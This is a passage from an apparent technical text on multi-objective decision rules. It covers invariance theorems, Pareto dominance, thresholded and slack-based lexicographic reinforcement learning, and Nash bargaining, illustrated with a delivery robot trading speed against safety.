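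Leximin compares the lowest entry in each vector, then the second lowest if those tie, and so on. Leximax does the same starting from the highest entry. Separability means that objectives on which two options tie don't affect how the options compare. Continuity means that if one option ranks strictly above another, a small enough change in their values can't reverse the order. Lexicographic orders aren't continuous, because a tiny loss on the first objective can outweigh any gain on the second.

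Leximin requires the designer to compare levels across objectives. If we apply it to the robot's deliveries per hour and p, the lowest entry is always p, so the order is C, B, D, A. If we replace p with the mean number of trips to a collision, the vectors for A, B, C and D are (10, 10), (6, 25), (2, 100) and (5, 16.7), and the order becomes A, B, D, C. Rescaling one objective made A and C swap places, whereas applying the same increasing function to both objectives would have left the order unchanged.

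The result for weighted sums uses the proof above up to step 5, before separate changes of unit rule out all but one weight. If the ranking must also be symmetric, the weights must be equal, and continuity is no longer needed. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) observe that, among the conditions they consider, equal-weight sums and leximin differ only in the permitted rescalings. Both rankings remain possible if the only permitted rescaling applies the same affine function to every objective.

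A weighted product raises each objective to a fixed power and multiplies the results. Changing the unit of one objective multiplies every option's score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Suppose the robot's score is s · pᵏ, where s is deliveries per hour. B has the highest score if k is between about 7.9 and 35.7, whether the designer counts deliveries per hour or per day. With equal powers, the weighted product is Nash's rule for choosing a bargaining agreement.

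The powers have no units, but they set an exchange rate. With k = 20, a 1% increase in p is worth roughly as much as a 20% increase in deliveries. The powers also have to change if the scale changes in any other way. On the scale of trips to a collision, B scores highest only for powers between about 0.56 and 0.79.

The product depends on each objective having a fixed zero. If the designer may also add the same constant to every objective, and negative values are possible, we are back to a priority order. The 1977 paper proves this by showing that common shifts and separate units together produce separate shifts. For example, start with any pair of values (x, y) and take four permitted steps:

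1. Add 1 to both objectives, which gives (x + 1, y + 1).
2. Double the first, which gives (2x + 2, y + 1).
3. Subtract 1 from both, which gives (2x + 1, y).
4. Halve the first, which gives (x + 0.5, y).

Together, the steps raise the first objective by 0.5 and leave the second unchanged.

### Giving up completeness

Pareto dominance doesn't rank all pairs, but it meets every other condition of the theorem. It applies to any table, compares two options by their own values alone, ranks an option above any other that is worse on every objective, and doesn't change when each objective is rescaled separately. d'Aspremont and Gevers describe the ranking as very incomplete but note that it is consistent with the strongest of their invariance conditions.

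One option ranks above another in every lexicographic order exactly when it dominates the other. If neither dominates, each is better on some objective and ranks higher when that objective comes first. A designer who accepts the theorem's conditions but can't decide which objective comes first can therefore rely only on dominance.

Leaving a pair unranked is different from declaring a tie. If the robot's unranked pairs were ties, A would tie with both B and D, so B and D would have to tie as well.

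Adding the stronger kind of symmetry extends dominance to more pairs, but the extension is not invariant even to a change of unit. Under a principle that Suppes proposed, one option ranks above another if it is better on every objective than some rearrangement of the other's values. For example, (10, 1) ranks above (0, 9) because it is better than (9, 0) on both objectives. Dividing the first objective by 10 changes the two vectors to (1, 1) and (0, 9), and neither then ranks above the other.

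Relying on dominance becomes more limiting as the number of objectives grows. Giagkiozis and Fleming (2015), in *Methods for Multi-Objective Optimization*, explain this by dividing the space around an option into regions, according to whether each objective is higher or lower. With k objectives there are 2ᵏ regions. One contains options that are better on every objective, another contains those that are worse on every objective, and the remaining 2ᵏ − 2 contain options that dominance can't compare with the original.

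We can also calculate the expected size of the Pareto set. Suppose there are n random options whose k objectives are independent and vary continuously, so that ties have probability zero. Let E_k(n) be the expected number of undominated options.

1. Sort the options by the first objective, best first. Only the options ahead of the i-th can dominate it.
2. The i-th option is therefore undominated exactly when it belongs to the Pareto set of the first i options on the other k − 1 objectives.
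3. Because the objectives are independent, an option's place in this order gives no information about its other values. Each of the first i options is equally likely to be in that smaller Pareto set, whose expected size is E_{k−1}(i). The probability for the i-th option is therefore E_{k−1}(i)/i.
4. Adding these probabilities gives

E_k(n) = E_{k−1}(1)/1 + E_{k−1}(2)/2 + … + E_{k−1}(n)/n.

With one objective, there is a single best option, so E₁(n) = 1. With two, E₂(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about 7.5 for 1,000 options. Applying the formula repeatedly gives the values for three or more objectives.

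| Number of objectives | Expected undominated options out of 1,000 | Share of pairs that dominance leaves unranked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 29 | 75% |
| 4 | 76 | 88% |
| 5 | 157 | 94% |
| 10 | 765 | 99.8% |

With two independent objectives, dominance narrows 1,000 options to a list short enough for a person to read. With ten, it eliminates fewer than a quarter of them. Real objectives are rarely independent, and the Pareto set is smaller when they tend to rise together and larger when they conflict. If two objectives are exactly opposed, every option is undominated.

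This growth also affects search algorithms that use dominance to decide which candidates to keep. Giagkiozis and Fleming explain that undominated candidates come to fill almost the whole population, so dominance gives the algorithm little indication of where to look next. But they found that a common alternative, scoring each candidate by its largest weighted shortfall, has almost the same chance of finding a better candidate if the search improves all objectives in a balanced way. They suggest that dominance-based algorithms do worse in practice because they don't keep this balance.

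### Real changes and changes of unit

The usual argument for the invariance condition is that units are arbitrary, so the ranking shouldn't depend on them. According to two critiques, this premise is true but doesn't justify the condition, which also restricts how a rule may respond when the options themselves change.

Suppose the robot's designer uses weights of 1 and 100 and ranks B first. The column for deliveries then changes from 10, 6, 2 and 5 to 80, 48, 16 and 40. Someone may have started counting deliveries per eight-hour day instead of per hour, in which case the robot is unchanged and B should still come first. Or a new motor may have made every policy eight times as fast. Choosing B over A then means giving up 32 deliveries per hour instead of 4 for the same gain in safety, and the designer might reasonably switch to A. The invariance condition requires the same ranking in both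 cases, because the rule uses only the numbers.

Sen noticed this ambiguity in 1977. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, illustrate it with two people whose well-being is (40, 70) under one option and (50, 50) under another. An observer prefers the first option because its total is higher, but would give priority to the worse-off person if anyone fell below a certain level. Everyone's well-being then halves, to (20, 35) and (25, 25), which is low enough for the observer to prefer the second option. Halving the unit of measurement then returns the numbers to (40, 70) and (50, 50). Pairwise independence requires the observer to prefer the first option again, although nobody's well-being has changed since the observer preferred the second.

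Morreau and Weymark propose giving the rule the scales as well as the numbers. The Pareto and independence conditions then apply only when the scales are fixed, and invariance applies only when nothing but the scales has changed. Morreau and Weymark agree with Sen that invariance is reasonable in that case. Once the designer has chosen a ranking for one set of scales, invariance determines the rankings for all the others. This is equivariance in the sense used here, and weighted sums have it under affine rescaling. The theorem excludes them only because it keeps the weights fixed when the units change.

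Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, goes further and removes the numbers altogether, defining rules directly on the quantities that they represent. One of his rules chooses a reference amount κᵢ for each individual, or here for each objective. An option ranks at least as high as another if

(difference on objective 1)/κ₁ + (difference on objective 2)/κ₂ + … ≥ 0.

For the robot, let κ₁ be one delivery per hour and κ₂ an increase of 0.01 in p. Moving from A to B then scores −4 + 6 = 2, so B ranks higher. If the designer counts deliveries per eight-hour day, the loss is 32 deliveries per day, but κ₁ is now 8, so the score is still 2. With the new motor, the loss is 32 deliveries per hour and κ₁ is still 1, so the score is −26 and A ranks higher. The rule is a weighted sum whose weights carry units, and it handles both cases correctly.

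This rule depends on the differences between values, not just their order. The same 0.01 increase in p corresponds to about 1 more trip at A's level of safety but 50 more between 0.98 and 0.99. Nebel therefore offers another rule, based on work by List, that uses only the order. It ranks options by the number of objectives on which they exceed a chosen level and breaks ties with a priority order. With levels of 4 deliveries per hour and a p of 0.95, B exceeds both levels and the others exceed one each. If safety comes first in the tie-break, the ranking is B, C, D, A. This ranking is complete, puts the compromise first, and stays the same under any separate rescaling of the objectives, as long as the designer converts the two levels as well.

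Both rules violate the theorem's invariance condition, since a large enough real change can move an option past a fixed level. But both use only information that the scales contain. Nebel compares this to a collector who wants only rocks above a certain hardness on the Mohs scale. That scale only orders minerals by hardness, and the collector uses nothing more than the order.

The best reply replaces the argument about units with a more general principle, which Nebel himself formulates. It requires the ranking to stay the same under any transformation that preserves all the relations among the values, even if the transformation is a real change and not just a change of units. One reason to accept it is that we may be able to judge how well off people are only by comparing them with other people or other options. If so, we could never detect a change that preserved all these comparisons, and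 a ranking that depended on such a change might be unknowable. A stronger version of the argument is that there is no difference to detect. Some philosophers similarly deny that everything could have had twice its actual mass.

Nebel finds neither version decisive. He sees no reason why the correct ranking must always be knowable, and he thinks our judgments about which options are better could themselves help us tell the two situations apart. He concedes that rules without special levels or amounts are simpler, and that we should prefer them if other things are equal. He also accepts that some violations of the principle are absurd, such as a rule that picks an arbitrary numerical scale for each person's ordering and adds up the results. He compares this rule to ranking objects by the sum of their mass in grams and height in inches.

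The reply applies more to some of a system's objectives than to others, depending on what they measure. The argument from undetectable changes has little force for deliveries, because anyone can check whether the robot made 10 or 80. It is stronger for a reward model's scores. If all the scores for a prompt rise by the same amount, developers can't tell from the comparisons they trained the model on whether the answers have improved or only the zero point has moved.

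The critique is also compatible with a narrower reading of the theorem. Each of Nebel's alternatives contains constants, such as κ₁ or a level of 0.95, that someone has to choose, whether or not choosing them counts as comparing the objectives. A designer who states no such constants but wants a complete ranking that compares options two at a time must use a priority order.

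## Thresholds and slack in lexicographic specifications

Under a strict priority order, a later objective counts only when options tie exactly on all the earlier ones, and such ties are rare when objectives vary continuously. With safety first, the delivery robot's designer gets C, even if C makes only one delivery a month. A designer can relax the order with a threshold, beyond which further safety doesn't count, or with slack, an allowed shortfall from the best available safety. Both are constants that someone has to choose, and rescaling affects them differently.

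Ties are more common when an objective has a ceiling. For example, many routes may reach a destination with certainty, and the next objective can then determine which one to take. But a learning program works with estimates, so two equally good actions might have estimated values of 5.01 and 4.98. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) prove in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that a program can learn a strict priority order, but their program still has to treat values within a small tolerance of each other as ties.

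### Clipping at a threshold

A thresholded lexicographic order has a threshold τᵢ for every objective except the last. The designer replaces each value vᵢ with the smaller of vᵢ and τᵢ, leaves the last objective as it is, and compares the resulting vectors lexicographically. Tercan and Prabhu credit Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998) with the learning algorithm for such orders on which later work builds. With safety first and a threshold of 0.95, the robot's policies rank as follows:

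| Policy | Probability p | p clipped at 0.95 | Deliveries per hour | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 10 | 4 |
| B | 0.96 | 0.95 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.95 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0.94 | 0.94 | 5 | 3 |

B and C tie on clipped safety, so B ranks higher because it is faster. A and D both miss the threshold, so their order still depends on safety.

This specification is equivariant under every separate rescaling. If φ is strictly increasing, then

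min(φ(v), φ(τ)) = φ(min(v, τ)).

Clipping rescaled values at the converted threshold therefore gives the same result as clipping and then rescaling, and rescaling the clipped values doesn't change the lexicographic order. The converted threshold depends only on φ and τ, so 0.95 becomes 20 trips whichever policies are available.

With thresholds, the designer can also select any policy in the Pareto set, on any scale, by setting each threshold to that policy's own value. No other policy can meet all these thresholds and do better on the last objective, because it would then dominate the chosen one. By contrast, no weighted sum selects B when the designer measures safety in trips.

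Like rounding, clipping can make a policy tie with one that dominates it. The designer can prevent this by using unclipped safety as a final tie-breaker.

An ordinary constraint, p ≥ 0.95, would also select B. The two specifications differ when no policy meets the threshold. If the threshold is 0.995, the constrained problem has no solution, but the thresholded order still selects the safest policy, C.

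Tercan and Prabhu use this connection to reduce a thresholded problem to a series of constrained ones. If some policy meets all the thresholds, their order of importance doesn't matter, and the designer can treat them as ordinary constraints. Otherwise, the designer can add them one at a time, most important first, until no policy meets them all. This requires solving at most about one constrained problem per objective, and a binary search requires fewer. In practice, it's hard to tell whether no policy meets a set of thresholds or the learning program just hasn't found one yet.

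### The exchange rate behind a threshold

A designer can set a threshold without stating an exchange rate, but the threshold still determines how much speed the robot gives up for safety.

| Threshold on p | Threshold in trips | Selected policy | Deliveries per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.90 | up to 10 | A | 10 |
| above 0.90, up to 0.96 | above 10, up to 25 | B | 6 |
| above 0.96 | above 25 | C | 2 |

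Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.96 leaves the choice at B. Raising it to 0.97 changes the choice to C, which increases p by 0.03 and reduces deliveries by four per hour. In a weighted sum, the designer would get the same change by raising the safety weight above 133.3.

Constrained optimisation makes this exchange rate precise. To maximise speed s subject to p ≥ τ, we can instead maximise

s + λ(p − τ)

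for a suitable number λ ≥ 0, called the Lagrange multiplier. It is also the rate at which the best achievable speed falls as the threshold rises.

Suppose the robot can choose a policy at random when it enters service. At a threshold of 0.95, the fastest option is to follow B with probability 5/6 and A otherwise, which averages 6.67 deliveries per hour. Raising the threshold by 0.01 reduces this average by 0.67, so the rate λ is 66.7. At a threshold of 0.97, the fastest option mixes B and C, and λ is 133.3. In a weighted sum, A ties with B at a weight of 66.7, and B ties with C at 133.3. A designer who sets the threshold at 0.95 therefore accepts a rate of 66.7 without stating it, and the rate would change if other policies became available.

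Random choices break the equivariance here, as they did for dominance. A robot that follows C with probability 1/9 and A otherwise averages 20 trips to a collision and makes 9.1 deliveries per hour. It meets the threshold of 20 trips, although its p is only 0.91.

### Slack below the best value

*Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) uses slack to relax priority orders. Its example is the driver of a semi-autonomous car, who wants a short journey but also little manual driving. Tercan and Prabhu use a similar case to distinguish slack from a threshold. A traveller who has to arrive within 30 minutes sets a threshold, while one who accepts a journey up to 20% slower than the fastest allows slack.

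A lexicographic choice with slack proceeds in steps:

1. Find the best available value V₁* of the most important objective.
2. Keep every option whose value is at least V₁* − δ₁, where δ₁ is the slack.
3. Repeat both steps for the next objective, using only the options that remain.
4. Choose the best remaining option on the last objective.

With safety first and a slack of 0.035, the lowest acceptable p is 0.955. B and C remain, and B wins.

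Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein apply this kind of specification to side effects the designer did not foresee. Their agent learns a penalty for side effects from feedback while it works, then chooses actions under a priority order with slack. They report that this method reduced side effects in three test domains.

#### Converting a fixed slack

Unlike a threshold, a slack may have no fixed equivalent on another scale. When C is available, the lowest acceptable p is 0.955, which corresponds to 22.2 trips. This is 77.8 below C's 100, so a slack of 0.035 in p is equivalent to 77.8 trips. When C is unavailable, the best p is B's 0.96 and the lowest acceptable p is 0.925, which corresponds to 13.3 trips. This is 11.7 below B's 25, so the same slack is equivalent to 11.7 trips.

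In general, a slack of δ becomes

δ′ = φ(V*) − φ(V* − δ).

For an affine rescaling φ(x) = ax + b, the converted slack δ′ is aδ, whatever the best value V* is. No other strictly increasing function makes δ′ independent of V* for every slack δ. If δ′ depends only on δ, the converted slacks for δ and ε must add up to the converted slack for δ + ε, because lowering the value by δ and then by ε is the same as lowering it by δ + ε. Since δ′ also increases with δ, it must be proportional to δ, which makes φ affine.

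#### Percentages

Stating slack as a percentage of the best value removes the effect of units, but not of other changes of scale. With a slack of 5%, the lowest acceptable p is 0.9405, so B and C qualify, D just misses, and B wins. On the scale of trips, the lowest acceptable mean is 95, so only C qualifies. A slack of 5% is also less strict than it sounds, because a p of 0.9405 means a 5.95% chance of a collision, almost six times C's 1%.

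Even "at most 20% slower" is ambiguous, because it can refer to the time per delivery or to the number of deliveries per hour. If policy A makes a delivery every 6 minutes, taking 20% longer means one every 7.2 minutes. Making 20% fewer deliveries means 8 per hour instead of 10, or one every 7.5 minutes.

Relative slack can also fail when values are negative. Tercan and Prabhu require a value of at least (1 − η) times the best, where η is the percentage of slack. If the fastest policy takes 6 minutes, the designer might record this as −6 so that higher is better. With 20% slack, a policy must then score at least −4.8, so not even the fastest qualifies. Skalse and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the percentage of the best value's absolute value from the best value.

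| Constant | After adding a constant to the objective | After a unit change | After a curved rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | convert it like any other value | convert it like any other value | convert it like any other value |
| Fixed slack | no change needed | multiply it by the same factor | new amount generally depends on the best value |
| Percentage slack | new percentage depends on the best value | no change needed | new percentage generally depends on the best value |

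### Cycles and unused policies

It may seem simpler to compare policies two at a time and ignore any difference in p of up to 0.035. But suppose that A's p were 0.93 instead of 0.90:

| Comparison | Difference in p | Deliveries per hour | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.03, ignored | 10 and 6 | A |
| B and C | 0.03, ignored | 6 and 2 | B |
| A and C | 0.06, counted | 10 and 2 | C |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so these comparisons don't fit any ranking. The cycle arises because two differences that are each small enough to ignore add up to one that is too large to ignore.

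Measuring the shortfall from the best available policy avoids the cycle. With all four policies available and A's p still at 0.93, the lowest acceptable p is 0.955, and B wins. However, the choice depends on policies that the robot doesn't use. If C becomes unavailable, the lowest acceptable p falls to 0.925 and A wins, which makes the robot less safe. Adding a policy can make the robot safer. A policy with 0.1 deliveries per hour and a p of 0.999 would raise the lowest acceptable p to 0.964, and C would replace B.

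Thresholds and fixed bands avoid both problems, because a policy's clipped value or band doesn't depend on the alternatives. For example, the designer could treat every p from 0.90 to just under 0.95 as equal, and every p from 0.95 upwards as equal. B then wins with or without C, and the designer can convert the edges of the bands to another scale, as with thresholds. However, bands ignore a difference of 0.04 within one band but count a difference of 0.001 across an edge. Skalse and colleagues suggest a similar device, in which the program stores its estimates at low precision and the rounding error serves as the tolerance.

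### Slack at every decision

Many learning programs apply slack to each decision, although designers usually think of it as a limit on a policy's total loss. In each state s, such a program estimates Q(s, a), the expected total discounted reward after taking action a, and accepts any action whose value is within δ of the best.

Small losses then accumulate. Skalse and colleagues prove that the total loss is at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and that no smaller bound holds in general. Their example has a single state and two actions, one with a reward of δ and the other with no reward. Choosing the unrewarded action once costs δ, so it is always acceptable, but choosing it forever costs

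δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ).

With a discount factor of 0.99, this is 100 times the slack at each decision. To guarantee a total loss of at most Δ, the designer could allow at most (1 − γ)Δ per decision.

According to Tercan and Prabhu, Wray and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to the desired policy if the slacks are suitable, but such slacks are generally too tight to express what users want. Tercan and Prabhu add that Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein (2015) found a looser approach potentially useful in practice, although it lacks this guarantee. *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray and Zilberstein, 2015) extends slack to agents that observe their state only partially. Wray and Zilberstein again proved correctness only within strong bounds on the slack. They tested their algorithms on road data from ten cities, with journey time and time spent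 driving autonomously as objectives.

Slack can be defined in terms of the agent's action probabilities, which have no unit, instead of values. Tercan and Prabhu mention a 2023 method for urban driving, by Zhang, Lin and others, that does this.

### Thresholds in Q-learning

Q-learning repeatedly moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The thresholded version keeps separate estimates for each objective. In each state, it finds the actions that are acceptable on the most important objective, then narrows these down using the next objective, and so on.

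The 1998 algorithm clips the estimates themselves. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Li and Czarnecki, describes its update as an approximation. In simplified form, the update sets the clipped value of an action to

min(τᵢ, expected reward + γ × best clipped value in the next state).

Clipping at every step can make an action look worse than it is. Suppose the threshold is 10, there is no discounting, and an action has a reward of −3 and leads to a state with value 12. The action's value is 9, but the update clips the state's value to 10 and gives the action 10 − 3 = 7. Tercan and Prabhu report that Li and Czarnecki found the bias of the 1998 update especially problematic with neural networks. Li and Czarnecki therefore estimate unclipped values and apply slack only when the agent chooses an action.

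Tercan and Prabhu also summarise experiments that Vamplew and others published in 2011. Thresholded Q-learning did much better than weighted sums when most solutions lay on concave parts of the Pareto front, as B does on the scale of trips. Weighted sums did better when the agent received rewards along the way, not only at the end, because thresholded Q-learning ignores past rewards. For example, an agent that needs a total of 10 and already has 8 needs only 2 more, but the algorithm still compares its future reward with 10.

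#### A maze that defeats all three rules

Tercan and Prabhu found another failure in a small maze. The goal is two steps from the start, with a bad tile in between, and a detour around the tile takes four steps. The first priority is to reach the goal, which brings a reward of 1, and the second is to avoid bad tiles. A sensible agent would take the detour to the goal.

Because of discounting, the value of an action on the main objective depends on how many steps remain. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values are:

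| Where the agent is | Action | Value on the main objective |
|---|---|---|
| Start | go straight over the bad tile | 0.90 |
| Start | begin the detour | 0.73 |
| End of the detour, beside the goal | enter the goal | 1.00 |
| End of the detour, beside the goal | walk into the wall and stay put | 0.90 |

The agent has to accept the detour at the start and reject staying put beside the goal. The objective of avoiding bad tiles can't rule out staying put, because neither action there touches a bad tile.

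- A threshold low enough to accept 0.73 at the start also accepts 0.90 beside the goal.
- A fixed slack must be at least 0.17 to allow the detour, but less than 0.10 to rule out staying put. Tercan and Prabhu show that some slack meets both conditions only if the discount factor is below about 0.62, whereas designers usually set it close to 1.
- A percentage slack that allows a detour of two extra steps also allows one wasted step, and the agent can waste a step again and again.

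Under any of these rules, the agent may never reach the goal. In a longer maze, the agent passes four rows of bad tiles and can avoid each row by taking two extra steps. The first and last rows have the larger penalty, so a designer might want detours around only those two. A threshold that allows the first detour also allows all the later ones, and a fixed slack that allows the last detour also allows all the earlier ones. A percentage slack allows either all the detours or none.

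The problem is caused by using the same constant in every state, not by the thresholded order itself. If we apply a threshold of 0.7 only to a policy's total value from the start, the detour meets it with a value of 0.73, and a policy that never reaches the goal fails with a value of 0.

#### Adding the past to the state

Some of these difficulties disappear if the state includes running totals, as in Kim and colleagues' method. In an example from Tercan and Prabhu, a driver has a budget for road tolls, which an employer will reimburse, and wants to reach the most enjoyable destination within it. The state consists of the current city and the money left. On arrival, the reward is the pleasure of the destination if the driver kept to the budget, and otherwise a penalty proportional to the overspend. If every pleasure is positive, this single reward ranks any two journeys as the thresholded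 order does.

The agreement can fail when journeys have uncertain results. Suppose that a safe policy always gives a pleasure of 5 within the budget, while a risky one is equally likely to give a pleasure of 20 within the budget or an overspend of $1. With a penalty of 1 per dollar, the risky policy has the higher average reward, 9.5. With a penalty of 20 per dollar, its average is 0, which is lower than the safe policy's 5. The size of the penalty doesn't affect whether a successful journey ranks above one over budget, but when results are uncertain it determines how much pleasure makes up for the risk of overspending.

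### Projecting gradients

Tercan and Prabhu also propose a method that adjusts the policy's parameters directly and applies each threshold to the total reward of a run. At each update, it works as follows:

1. Find the most important objective that is below its threshold. If there is none, use the last objective.
2. Start with the direction of this objective's gradient.
3. For each more important objective, check that the direction is within an angle of 90° − Δ of that objective's gradient. If it isn't, turn it until it is.
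4. If the final direction passes all these checks, take a small step along it. Otherwise, stop.

The angle Δ is a safety margin. Without it, the direction could be at right angles to the gradient of a more important objective. An infinitely small step would leave that objective unchanged, but a step of finite size can lower it, as a straight step sideways on a round hill leads slightly downhill. Tercan and Prabhu prove that if the objectives are smooth and concave and the steps are small enough, the objectives that have reached their thresholds don't fall. The current objective keeps rising until no direction meets the safety margin.

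Smooth rescalings with positive slopes change only the lengths of the gradients, and Δ has no unit, so these directions stay the same. The designer only has to convert the thresholds, although the size of each step may change.

The margin can be wasteful because it protects objectives that are already well above their thresholds. Tercan and Prabhu therefore tested a variant that protects only those without room to spare. On a simple problem with two functions and a threshold of −0.5 for the more important one, the original method reached −0.450 and −0.580. The variant reached −0.496 and −0.554, using almost all the room above the threshold to improve the second function. Its path was less smooth because it repeatedly overshot and then corrected.

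They also tried a maze, the original type of problem, with ten training runs for each order of priorities. They counted a run as successful if the learned policy succeeded in 90 of 100 episodes.

| Main objective | Other objective | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid bad tiles | Reach the goal quickly | 7 of 10 |
| Reach the goal | Avoid bad tiles | 4 of 10 |

This improves on thresholded Q-learning, which fails in both settings, but four successes in ten is a low rate for a small maze. Tercan and Prabhu used one of the simplest policy-gradient algorithms and expect more stable ones to do better.

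In another test, the agent makes five left-or-right choices that lead to one of 32 fruits, each with different amounts of six nutrients. The projection method learned to find the fruit that best fitted the priorities and thresholds, but only with a suitable Δ. Thresholded Q-learning and a version of the projection method without a safety margin both failed. These results are averages over only three runs.

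### Small tolerances for strict priorities

The methods of Skalse and colleagues and LPPG-RL (2025) use small tolerances because they are meant to enforce a strict priority order. Skalse and colleagues' version of Q-learning provably converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if, among other conditions, the tolerance is positive but smaller than the smallest gap between the values of two actions in any state. This must mean the smallest nonzero gap, since otherwise no two actions could tie and later objectives would never count. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that designers generally can't know this gap in advance.

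For a larger tolerance τ, they prove that the first two objectives eventually fall short of their lexicographically optimal values by at most τ/(1 − γ). There is no such guarantee for a third objective. Suppose option A has values (0.99, 5, 100) and option B has values (0.985, 5.1, 0). A strict order selects A. With a tolerance of 0.01 on each objective, both options pass on the first objective but only B passes on the second, so B is selected and the third objective falls from 100 to 0.

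If the scale of the rewards is unknown, Skalse and colleagues suggest making the tolerance a percentage of the best value. They used 0.1%, 1% or 5% in different experiments. With a percentage tolerance, changing the unit of the rewards doesn't affect which actions tie, but adding a constant to every reward can. With a discount factor of 0.99, adding 1 to every reward in an endless task adds 100 to every action's value. If the best value was 2, a tolerance of 5% grows from 0.1 to 5.1, and actions that were clearly different before may now tie.

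They also propose methods that train the policy directly with Lagrange multipliers. While the program works on a lower-priority objective, it gives each more important objective an adjustable weight. The weight rises if that objective drops more than a small tolerance below the level it had reached, and falls otherwise. The program therefore trains on a weighted sum whose weights it finds itself.

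Skalse and colleagues compared their lexicographic methods with three algorithms for constrained problems, running each ten times in three simulated environments. The designer had to give the constrained algorithms explicit limits, while the lexicographic methods minimised a safety cost first and maximised reward second.

- **Balancing a pole on a cart that should stay in a safe region.** Lexicographic Q-learning was fairly safe and earned about as much reward as methods that ignore safety. In a separate test with tolerances from 0 to 1, its performance changed only gradually.
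- **Crossing a grid with unsafe squares.** Lexicographic Q-learning was the safest method but earned no reward at all. The two methods with Lagrange multipliers earned the most reward and were about as safe as two of the constrained algorithms.
- **Driving through a busy intersection.** Every method had about as many collisions as an agent that acted at random, but all of them still learned to earn more reward.

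Skalse and colleagues call the result at the intersection a graceful failure, because their methods went on to improve the second objective when they could make no progress on the first. Whether this is desirable depends on why safety came first. A designer who finds that many collisions unacceptable may prefer a threshold, since Tercan and Prabhu's projection method would keep optimizing safety until it reached the required level, and only then optimize reward.

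## Choosing one policy from the Pareto set

Pareto dominance narrows the delivery robot's four policies to A, B and C, but the robot can follow only one at a time. A designer who doesn't want to set weights, thresholds or slack can use a general selection rule, which takes the value vectors of the available policies and returns one policy. Several such rules make the same choice after a change of units, but the common ones can all change their choice under curved rescalings. Some rules make the same choice under every separate rescaling of the objectives, but unless they follow a priority order, their choice depends on which other policies are available.

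### The product rule

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can both gain from an agreement but prefer different ones. A number measures how good each agreement is for each person, and a reference point (d₁, d₂) gives what they get if they fail to agree. Nash's rule selects the agreement (v₁, v₂) with the largest product of gains,

(v₁ − d₁)(v₂ − d₂).

If we replace people with objectives and agreements with policies, this becomes a selection rule for the robot. Nash assumed that the available value vectors form a closed, bounded and convex set in which both people can gain. He showed that only the product rule has these four properties:

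- No available option is better than the chosen one for both people.
- If some options disappear but the chosen one remains, the choice stays the same.
- If swapping the two people leaves the set of value vectors unchanged, both receive the same gain.
- Multiplying one person's numbers by a positive constant doesn't change which agreement the rule selects.

The proof places the reference point at (0, 0).

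1. Choose units in which the option with the largest product is (1, 1).
2. No available option then has a sum above 2. If one did, convexity would make the whole segment from it to (1, 1) available, and points on that segment close to (1, 1) would have a product above 1.
3. The available set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the two people and has one side on the line v₁ + v₂ = 2. If the whole square were available, the first and third properties would select (1, 1).
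4. Shrinking the square back to the original set keeps (1, 1), so by the second property it is still the choice.

*Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) notes that the result extends to more than two parties. Kıbrıs (2008) writes in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that, without the symmetry condition, the other three conditions allow the weighted products described earlier.

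Someone has to choose the reference point for the robot. The table gives the products for a reference speed of zero and two reference levels of safety. A p of 0.89 corresponds to 9.1 trips.

| Policy | Probability scale, reference 0 | Trips scale, reference 0 | Probability scale, reference 0.89 | Trips scale, reference 9.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.00 | 100 | 0.10 | 9 |
| B | 5.76 | 150 | 0.42 | 95 |
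| C | 1.98 | 200 | 0.20 | 182 |
| D | 4.70 | 83 | 0.25 | 38 |

As with weighted products, changing the unit of speed has no effect. With zero as the reference, however, the rule selects A on the probability scale and C on the scale of trips. The two zeros are not the same level of safety, since a p of 0 means an average of one trip up to the first collision. Correcting this by using a reference of one trip doesn't change the result, because the products for A, B and C are then 90, 144 and 198, and the rule still selects C.

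On the probability scale, B wins if the reference p is between 0.81 and 0.945. On the scale of trips, C's product exceeds B's by 50 + 4r when the reference is r trips, so B never wins. In a negotiation, the reference point is what happens without an agreement. A robot has no obvious equivalent, unless the new policy will replace an existing one.

In Kıbrıs's example, the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff t between 0 and 1, and both get 0 if they fail to agree. If their payoffs are 1 − t and t, the product of the payoffs is largest at a tariff of 1/2. Doubling the Union's payoff leaves this tariff unchanged, but a curved rescaling of the country's payoff from t to √t lowers it to 1/3.

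In Nash's theory this change is intended. His numbers come from people's choices among gambles, so taking the square root describes a country that is more averse to risk. *An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property* (2014) points out that a rule based only on the order of the payoffs discards useful information. But the robot's two scales describe the same policies, with no change in anyone's attitude to risk.

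Nash's theorem also requires a convex set, and four policies don't form one. If the robot can choose a policy at random when it enters service, the product rule with a reference of zero still selects A on the probability scale. On the scale of trips, it now selects a mixture in which the robot follows C with probability 0.57 and A otherwise.

### Hypervolume

The product for a single policy is the area of a rectangle with the reference point and the policy at opposite corners. The hypervolume of a set of policies is the area their rectangles cover together, or the volume if there are more than two objectives. Some search algorithms use it to choose a few policies to represent the whole front. It suits this purpose because adding an undominated policy with a new value vector always increases the hypervolume if the policy exceeds the reference point on every objective.

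Suppose the robot's designer wants to keep two of the three policies in the Pareto set, and again uses a reference speed of zero.

| Pair | Probability scale, reference 0 | Trips scale, reference 0 | Probability scale, reference 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9.36 | 190 | 0.46 |
| A and C | 9.18 | 280 | 0.28 |
| B and C | 5.82 | 300 | 0.48 |

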